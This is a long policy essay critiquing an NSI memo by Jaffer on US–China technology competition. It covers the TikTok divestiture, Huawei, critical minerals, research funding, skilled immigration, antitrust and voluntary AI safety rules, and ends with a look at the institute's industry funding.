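The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025 without dissent, but on narrower grounds. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices found that keeping 170 million people's data from China met that test regardless of what users said on TikTok, and that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. They therefore did not rule on the algorithm. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the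 result, was glad they had not endorsed the manipulation argument, writing that "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'"

The officials therefore won the case on half of their argument. The ruling also established less about the facts than it may seem to. The Court answered the complaint that the harm was speculative by saying that judges owe deference to Congress's predictions and that the fear was a reasonable inference, even if China had not yet taken any data. On the security agreement, it said the government need not choose the least restrictive remedy. It never decided whether the agreement would have worked, though Gorsuch thought the government's rejection of it "well founded".

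### The joint venture

TikTok went offline for a few hours that weekend and then came back, according to Wiggin and Dana's *Supreme Court Update* (2025). President Trump, who took office the next day, postponed enforcement five times, according to The Week's *TikTok finalizes deal creating US version*. The law had allowed one extension. On 25 September 2025, ten days after American and Chinese negotiators agreed on a framework, he declared the planned arrangement a qualified divestiture and allowed another 120 days to complete it, according to *TikTok Divestiture Deal Revolves Around IP Considerations* (Keller, Chuck and Cummings, 2025).

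The deal closed on 22 January 2026. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reported that Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX together own 45% of the new joint venture. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the act treats a company as under foreign control. It also keeps the algorithm and licenses a copy to the joint venture, which is supposed to retrain it on American users' data. Beijing had some influence over this arrangement because it has restricted the export of social media algorithms since August 2020, and an outright sale would have needed its approval.

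Much of this resembles the agreement Washington had rejected. Oracle again safeguards the data and the code, and the venture kept the name of the old plan's subsidiary. Fortune (2026) identified ownership as the key difference. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded in *Five Takeaways From the TikTok Deal* (2026) that the 2022 proposal had probably been sufficient.

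The change of ownership matters for the data because the people who decide who may see it now answer mainly to non-Chinese investors and are not bound by Chinese law as ByteDance is. It is unclear how complete the separation is. Four months after the deal closed, Senator Markey, a Democrat who had opposed the law, was still asking the venture what information flows back to ByteDance.

The deal does much less about the algorithm. The act forbade cooperation on it, and a continuing licence looks very much like cooperation. Trump's order promised "intense monitoring" of software updates and algorithms, and Lawfare asked why anyone would need that if the relationship had ended. Markey also describes how ByteDance could hide a malicious change in an urgent security patch. The venture would then have to either install the patch quickly, without a proper review, or leave its users exposed while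 it read the code.

Retraining may not help much either. Michael Sobolik, a critic of the deal, told PBS in *National security experts argue U.S. TikTok deal falls short* that the training data mattered less than what the algorithm emphasises or censors, which he believed Beijing would still control. As evidence, he said TikTok had boosted pro-Hamas content after the attacks of October 2023. TikTok denied favouring either side and said young Americans already leaned towards the Palestinians. It is very hard to tell from public evidence whether a biased algorithm or a young audience explains what spread on the app. This supports the officials' claim that manipulation would be difficult to detect, but it also makes Sobolik's example weak evidence.

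The settlement falls short of the officials' own standard. They had judged code review and outside monitoring inadequate while ByteDance supplied the algorithm, and ByteDance still supplies it. FDD (2026), from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, also found that Beijing could still influence the app's content. The Atlantic Council's *TikTok’s new ownership structure doesn’t solve security concerns for Americans* agrees that the deal changes little, but its reason also weakens the briefs' argument. Beijing does not need to own a platform to run influence operations on it. Even after a complete divestiture, Chinese propagandists could have opened accounts on TikTok, as they do on American networks.

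### Huawei and foreign networks

Jaffer told the Senate in September 2024 that China was trying to embed its technology around the world to gather intelligence and shape political, economic and military conditions. Huawei, the largest maker of telecoms equipment, is the main example. Its equipment carries the traffic of everyone on the network, whatever apps they use, and its engineers often maintain and update it for years after the sale. A hostile supplier could in principle copy the traffic or shut the network down.

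Washington acted on Chinese network equipment before it acted on TikTok. Pai and Feddo's (2024) *Brief of Amici Curiae Former Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission*, which supports the TikTok law, describes how the commission barred companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker. Congress passed a law backing the policy, and in 2021 it told the commission to stop approving certain new equipment from such makers for sale at all.

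Removing equipment that was already installed proved harder. In a post on NSI's blog, Chipman (2023) described Huawei and ZTE gear as "still burrowed deep" in rural American networks. The small carriers that had bought it because it was cheap could not afford to replace it. Congress had set aside $1.9 billion of the roughly $5 billion needed, and did not supply the rest until December 2024. Britain has told its carriers to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and Germany is removing it in stages. Many poorer countries still buy from Huawei because it is cheaper and Chinese state banks lend them the money.

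Britain's experience with Huawei also bears on TikTok. From 2010 a special centre inspected Huawei's code under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious flaws and said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment's safety. Officials blamed the flaws on poor engineering, not on the Chinese state. Years of inspection had found many bugs but had not settled whether Britain could trust the supplier. TikTok's new owners face a similar task with an algorithm that changes more often.

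Removing Huawei's equipment closes only one route into American networks, however. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers, known as Salt Typhoon, had broken into several of the country's largest telephone companies. These companies relied mainly on Western equipment, but they had badly secured routers.

### Critical minerals and China's own controls

The danger with raw materials is that China could cut off supplies. Chips, batteries and weapons need critical minerals such as rare earths, gallium and cobalt, which few countries supply. Jaffer cites a 2023 Goldman Sachs paper that puts China's share of the world's rare earth refining at 85–90%. For the grades that electric car batteries need, the paper puts China's share of refining at 68% for cobalt, 65% for nickel and 60% for lithium.

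The position has improved little since. The International Energy Agency calculated that in 2024 China refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets, though it mined only about 60% of them. China was the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals the agency studied, with an average share of around 70%. The exception was nickel, where Indonesia leads, although Chinese companies own many of the smelters there. Opening mines elsewhere is not enough, because much of the ore would still go to China for processing.

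Beijing has used this position several times. Jaffer's source mentions an embargo on rare earths to Japan in 2010 and a reported halt in graphite exports to Sweden in 2020. From August 2023, Chinese exporters needed a licence to sell gallium, which is used in radar and fast electronics, or germanium, which is used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. Chipman's NSI post on the move is titled "When Do Export Controls Work?" The licence requirement applied to every destination, although Jaffer's source describes it as a control on exports to the United States. China banned exports of the two metals to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington made a large addition to the Entity List.

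Such controls work when the buyer has no other supplier and cannot get the goods through a third country. Gallium meets the first condition, since China makes about 98% of the raw metal. The second condition is harder to meet. Reuters found in 2025 that antimony, another metal under the ban, was reaching American buyers through Thailand and Mexico, much as Nvidia's chips reach China through its neighbours. Beijing suspended the ban for a year in November 2025.

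Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and within weeks carmakers ran short of magnets and some stopped production lines. That July Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again, which Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said was part of a deal over magnets. America's dependence on Chinese minerals had thus weakened its chip controls. In October 2025 Beijing went further and claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1% of Chinese rare earths by value, closely copying Washington's rules on foreign products. It suspended that measure too after Trump and Xi met.

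China now proposes to control AI exports as well. A draft of 16 October 2026 covers 23 technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could keep using them through websites and apps. Technology already released as open source would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reported that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The exemptions matter to the American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models, since Beijing cannot recall models they have already downloaded but could still withhold new ones.

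### Ally-shoring

NSI recommends reducing this dependence through ally-shoring, which means moving production out of China to friendly countries as well as to the United States. This is more realistic than moving all of it to the United States. No American company makes a full range of mobile network equipment, for instance, so carriers that drop Huawei mostly turn to Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland or Samsung of South Korea. Australia has rare earths, and its largest producer refines them in Malaysia.

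Japan has been trying the longest to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths. After the 2010 embargo, it put public money into the Australian producer Lynas, built up stocks and learned to use less. China's share of its rare earth imports fell from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade or so. That is a real gain, but it took a determined government, and Japan still buys most of its rare earths from China.

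Price is the main obstacle. Chinese refiners benefit from scale, cheap credit and lax environmental rules, and when they flood the market, competitors elsewhere go bankrupt, as the owner of America's only large rare earth mine did in 2015. Private investors remember this. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in the mine's new owner, MP Materials, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Allies' refineries may need similar guarantees, and either taxpayers or the manufacturers who now buy more cheaply from China would have to pay for them.

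Production of some minerals is also hard to relocate for technical reasons. Gallium is a by-product of refining bauxite into alumina for aluminium, and most germanium comes from zinc smelting, so a country usually needs the larger industry before it can produce either. Allies also have their own interests. Malaysia, for instance, hosts data centres where Chinese companies rent advanced chips.

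## Research money, skilled workers and light regulation

The largest part of Jaffer's July 2023 memo covers how the United States can stay ahead through its own efforts. Jaffer wants the government to spend more on science, reward private research through the tax system, subsidise chip factories and admit more skilled foreigners. He also wants it to leave successful technology companies alone unless they break existing law. This proposal is the most contested, and NSI's links with the technology industry are most relevant to it.

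### Research money and tax incentives

Jaffer argues that the government should pay for basic science because companies often cannot see a commercial use for it early enough. He says paying for such research barely interferes with private markets because it develops underlying capabilities rather than finished products. Official figures support him. The federal government funded only 18% of American research and development in 2022 but 40% of the basic research, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES). Businesses spent 79% of their research money in 2021 on development, which turns known science into products, and 7% on basic research, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*.

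Congress can authorise research money in one law and then provide much less in its yearly spending bills. After the America COMPETES Act of 2007, research agencies received about $77 billion less than planned. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised $174 billion over five years for science and training, and within a year the agencies' funding was nearly $3 billion short of the plan. Jaffer asked Congress to keep its promises this time, but it hasn't. The act authorised almost $18 billion for the National Science Foundation in 2026. The Trump administration asked for less than $4 billion, and Congress provided about half the authorised amount.

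Jaffer proposes tax and other incentives for private research in advanced computing, AI (including AI safety), leading-edge chips, critical minerals and cybersecurity. He wants similar help for companies that build data centres and networks in the United States and allied countries, so that the world keeps buying computing from them rather than from Huawei.

A tax incentive makes some unprofitable projects worth doing, but it also pays companies for projects they would have done anyway. This is a serious objection to subsidising data centres, because American companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on them. The case for research incentives is better. From 2022, companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years, so a firm that spent $10 million could deduct only $1 million in the first year, and a start-up could owe tax while losing money. Congress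 restored the immediate deduction in July 2025.

### Chip subsidies

The CHIPS Act offered $39 billion to companies that build or expand chip factories in the United States. Jaffer supports the funding but wants Congress to insist on conditions that keep taxpayers from funding companies that are building advanced capacity in China or transferring technology there. Under the act, a company that takes a grant and then significantly expands advanced production in China within ten years may have to pay the money back.

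He also thought Washington was neglecting commodity chips, the older and larger kind used in cars, appliances and weapons, while China was investing heavily in them. These chips are difficult to subsidise because buyers choose them on price. A grant helps build the factory, but the owner must then compete with Chinese producers for years, as a rare earth refinery must. Jaffer also asked for cheap capital for critical industries, which would help somewhat but would not guarantee customers.

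### Foreign talent

Jaffer wants to improve science teaching through grants to the states, but he admits that this will take a long time. Foreign graduates are available now. One of his sources, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that American chip companies would have 300,000 unfilled engineering vacancies by 2030. Yet many foreigners who study in the United States have to leave because they cannot get an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, which Congress limits to 85,000 a year for most employers. Jaffer recommends considering a list of changes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank:

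- issue at least 50% more H-1B visas
- remove the caps on green cards (permanent residence) for workers, and hand out all those Congress has already allowed
- let foreign graduates work for longer after their degrees, in any field and without entering the H-1B lottery
- create a visa for people who start companies

Jaffer also wants strict vetting before admission because he counts the recruitment of academics among China's methods. Vetting can uncover a link to the Chinese military, but it cannot predict which honest students will go home in ten years or whose families Beijing will threaten. Jaffer's argument is still stronger, because most Chinese students who earn American science doctorates have stayed, and refusing them work visas sends their knowledge to China sooner. Policy has since moved the other way, with President Trump imposing a $100,000 fee in September 2025 on new H-1B petitions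 for workers abroad.

### The argument against new antitrust laws

In December 2022 NSI published a background paper by Jaffer, *The Role of American Technology Sector*, with four aims, all of them concerned with the benefits of a strong technology industry. The memo builds on it to oppose two antitrust bills. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products over rivals', and the Open App Markets Act would have loosened Apple's and Google's hold on app stores. The argument has four steps:

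1. Private companies fund about 70% of American research and development.
2. Technology companies make up seven of the ten largest spenders, including the top five.
3. New restrictions on these companies would reduce their research or their ability to grow.
4. China would gain, because its own companies would escape the restrictions.

The first step is sound, though its figure is a little low. Businesses funded $673 billion, or 75%, of the $892 billion spent on U.S. R&D in 2022, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022*. But that includes drug makers, carmakers and all other businesses. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Intel and Microsoft together spent over $215 billion that year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech is a big deal in the strategic competition with China*. That is about a third of the business total, though their actual share is smaller because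 companies' accounts include research abroad. Their combined spending is still nearly twice the $112 billion the Pentagon requested for its own research.

The argument depends on the third step, for which Jaffer gives no estimate. Neither bill directly addressed research budgets. Apple might have spent less on research if its app store had earned less, or it might have spent more to keep its customers. Jaffer is more convincing when he argues that founders and investors may hold back if they think Congress will write special laws against whoever succeeds. But he does not weigh the risk that they may also hold back if a dominant platform can bury their product. ITIF's *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) makes a stronger case for large companies. Some technologies need development on a very large scale, and big companies also build data centres and undersea cables that others use.

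Competition can drive innovation too. In 1956 an antitrust settlement made the telephone monopoly AT&T license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, for free. The economist Martin Watzinger and his colleagues later found that this led to more inventions, mostly by young and small companies. Modern AI offers evidence for both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups that overtook much larger companies, but with money and computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

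In a 2021 letter to House members, reported by the Daily Caller News Foundation, two conservative technology groups countered that monopolies help Beijing, because it need only control one thing a giant company depends on to make that company serve Chinese interests. Apple's reliance on Chinese factories makes this plausible, but it doesn't prove that smaller companies would resist pressure better, since they may depend on the same suppliers.

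Jaffer also maintains that existing antitrust law is enough. The law did work against Google. In August 2024, a federal judge found that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. But the government had sued in October 2020 and did not get a remedy until September 2025, which is slow for a market that changes so quickly.

Congress passed neither bill. Fang's *Intelligence Officials Secretly Paid by Big Tech to Fight Antitrust Reforms* (2024) reports that every major technology antitrust bill of the previous four years had failed by June 2024. Even without these laws, the American lead over China in corporate research narrowed, as ITIF's *Tracking R&D Leadership* (2026) found from the accounts of the world's 2,000 largest research spenders. The lead might have narrowed further if the bills had passed.

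### Europe as a warning

In a section headed "Being 'behind' Europe is a good thing when it comes to regulation", the memo criticizes the Digital Markets Act, which restricts the largest platforms, and the Digital Services Act, which governs online content. Jaffer points out that the United States has grown faster than Europe and produced more successful technology companies.

However, the European Union adopted both acts in 2022, so they cannot explain a lead that Jaffer himself says America has held for "the last five decades at least". Earlier regulation may have contributed, and Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness partly blamed it, along with fragmented markets and a shortage of risk capital. Jaffer also complains that Europe's policies leave Chinese competitors "untouched", but two months after his memo, the European Commission included China's ByteDance among the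 first six companies bound by the Digital Markets Act. The other five were American, so his complaint that the burden falls mainly on American companies still stands.

### Voluntary rules for AI

Jaffer wants Congress to be cautious about AI as well. He proposes that the people who build the technology first write frameworks and best practices, which companies would adopt voluntarily. His model is the cybersecurity framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Congress could then create safe harbours, which shield companies from liability if they follow the agreed standard. Binding rules would come later, if there were a reason such as "a demonstrable market failure", and would build on the voluntary ones.

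Jaffer calls some warnings about AI "overwrought", and his footnote cites a May 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed that statement. Calling their warning overwrought is hard to reconcile with his memo's call for frameworks from "those closest to the actual creation of the technology". He has a stronger case against a story about a military drone that turned on its operator, because the story proved to be false.

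His test of market failure is also easier to meet than he suggests. A market fails in the textbook sense when a company's decisions harm people who have no say in them. American telephone companies had the voluntary cybersecurity framework for years before Salt Typhoon broke in through their badly secured routers, and much of the harm fell on their customers. If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients suffer most. A safe harbour would make this worse if the industry's standard were weak, because it would remove the threat of a lawsuit.

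Events in 2026 tested the voluntary approach. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the debate changed in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. In May, Mahmood wrote for the conservative America First Policy Institute that such releases were "now national security events" (*America Needs a Comprehensive National Security Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). President Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June. He again rejected "overly burdensome regulation" in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order disclaims any power to license models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026).

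The government was less restrained in practice. That same month, its intervention took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days, according to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. In August officials completed a voluntary framework for testing new models, but they had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Jaffer had told the Senate that companies need clear rules, which an unpublished framework does not give them.

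Jaffer's approach relies on companies to hold back voluntarily. A company that cancelled a new model's release because it disliked the test results, although no law required it to, would be showing the restraint he hopes for. But the company would also have chosen the tests and the passing mark, and a less careful rival could still release a similar model.

A company could also delay training its next model until its security improved, but this would achieve little if its competitors carried on. Jaffer argues that regulation helps China by slowing American companies. If so, voluntary delays would help China too.

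The administration has responded by asking for more promises. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had agreed to independent audits and stronger internal controls. On 3 December the companies and the White House set deadlines under this accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as nonbinding. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

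With outside auditors, a company would no longer be the only judge of its own models, but it could still ignore the auditors or leave the accord. A narrow law requiring outside tests of the most capable models, against a published standard, would bind careless companies as well as careful ones. It would also fit Jaffer's sequence, in which binding rules build on earlier voluntary ones. I think the case for such a law is now stronger than the case for waiting.

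The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* points out that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up regardless, which responds to the usual objection that regulation would help China catch up. The comparison is imperfect because many Chinese rules concern political content, not safety, but it shows that an industry can advance despite regulation.

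In June a Republican and a Democrat released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules and override state ones, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. Bullock considers the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far but thinks its limits on states make it harmful overall. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to want heavy rules and hopes the threat of a veto will produce light ones.

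### Links with industry

NSI has documented ties to technology companies, which would benefit from much of what Jaffer recommends, but those ties don't make his argument wrong. The 70% share comes from the Congressional Research Service, and the ranking of the top spenders comes from a Nasdaq article. The lack of evidence for his third step is a weakness regardless of who wrote the memo.

NSI presented the memo on Capitol Hill on 2 November 2023. According to NSI's *Innovation Race* (2023), Jaffer moderated a panel with Carl Holshouser of TechNet, Robert Strayer of the Information Technology Industry Council and Liza Tobin of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group founded by Eric Schmidt. TechNet and the council are trade associations that lobby for technology companies. The panel included no supporter of the antitrust bills.

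Jaffer is a partner at the venture capital firm Paladin Capital Group, as he disclosed in the first footnote of his January 2024 testimony. The memo's biographical note lists his university and government posts but not Paladin, though it is unclear whether he had joined the firm by then. His proposed tax incentives for cybersecurity could help the kind of companies Paladin backs. The antitrust argument is less obviously connected to Paladin's interests, because large platforms sometimes buy start-ups and sometimes compete with them.

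The memo cites a 2022 survey by the American Edge Project as evidence that Americans and Europeans want to cooperate against China, but doesn't mention who funded the group. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that American Edge had a single donation of $4 million in its first year and concludes that Facebook was the sole funder. Facebook told *The Washington Post* that it had given a "seed grant" and that the group had since gained many more supporters, according to Pixel Envy's *Reporting Live From This Glass House*. CNBC then traced a further $34 million to Facebook through an unnamed source, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group*. Facebook was therefore the founding funder and probably by far the largest before the survey, although nobody has shown who paid for the survey itself. Jaffer's case against the antitrust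 bills does not depend on the survey.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, also supports NSI. NSI's *Donations Policy* lists it alongside two trade groups, TechNet and the Software & Information Industry Association, but gives no amounts. Google gave $1 million to the Cyber and Tech Center's cybersecurity clinic, according to George Mason University. That money is for training students, not for policy papers.

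In its published response to concerns about donors, NSI says that its policy work is independent and that "Corporate donations do not fund new research." Its policy rules out gifts that would have "any measure of influence whatsoever" on its positions. The founder decides on potentially controversial gifts in consultation with the executive director, the advisory board's executive committee and the law school's dean. Jaffer is both founder and executive director, so he consults only the committee and the dean.

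The rule also covers only gifts. According to the National Security Institute's *Powering American Innovation* (2025), the Cyber and Tech Center (CTC) has a council of chief executives and technology investors that "drives CTC policy innovation" on subjects including competition policy and AI. Industry therefore has an open and official role in shaping the center's positions, whether or not its donations influence them.
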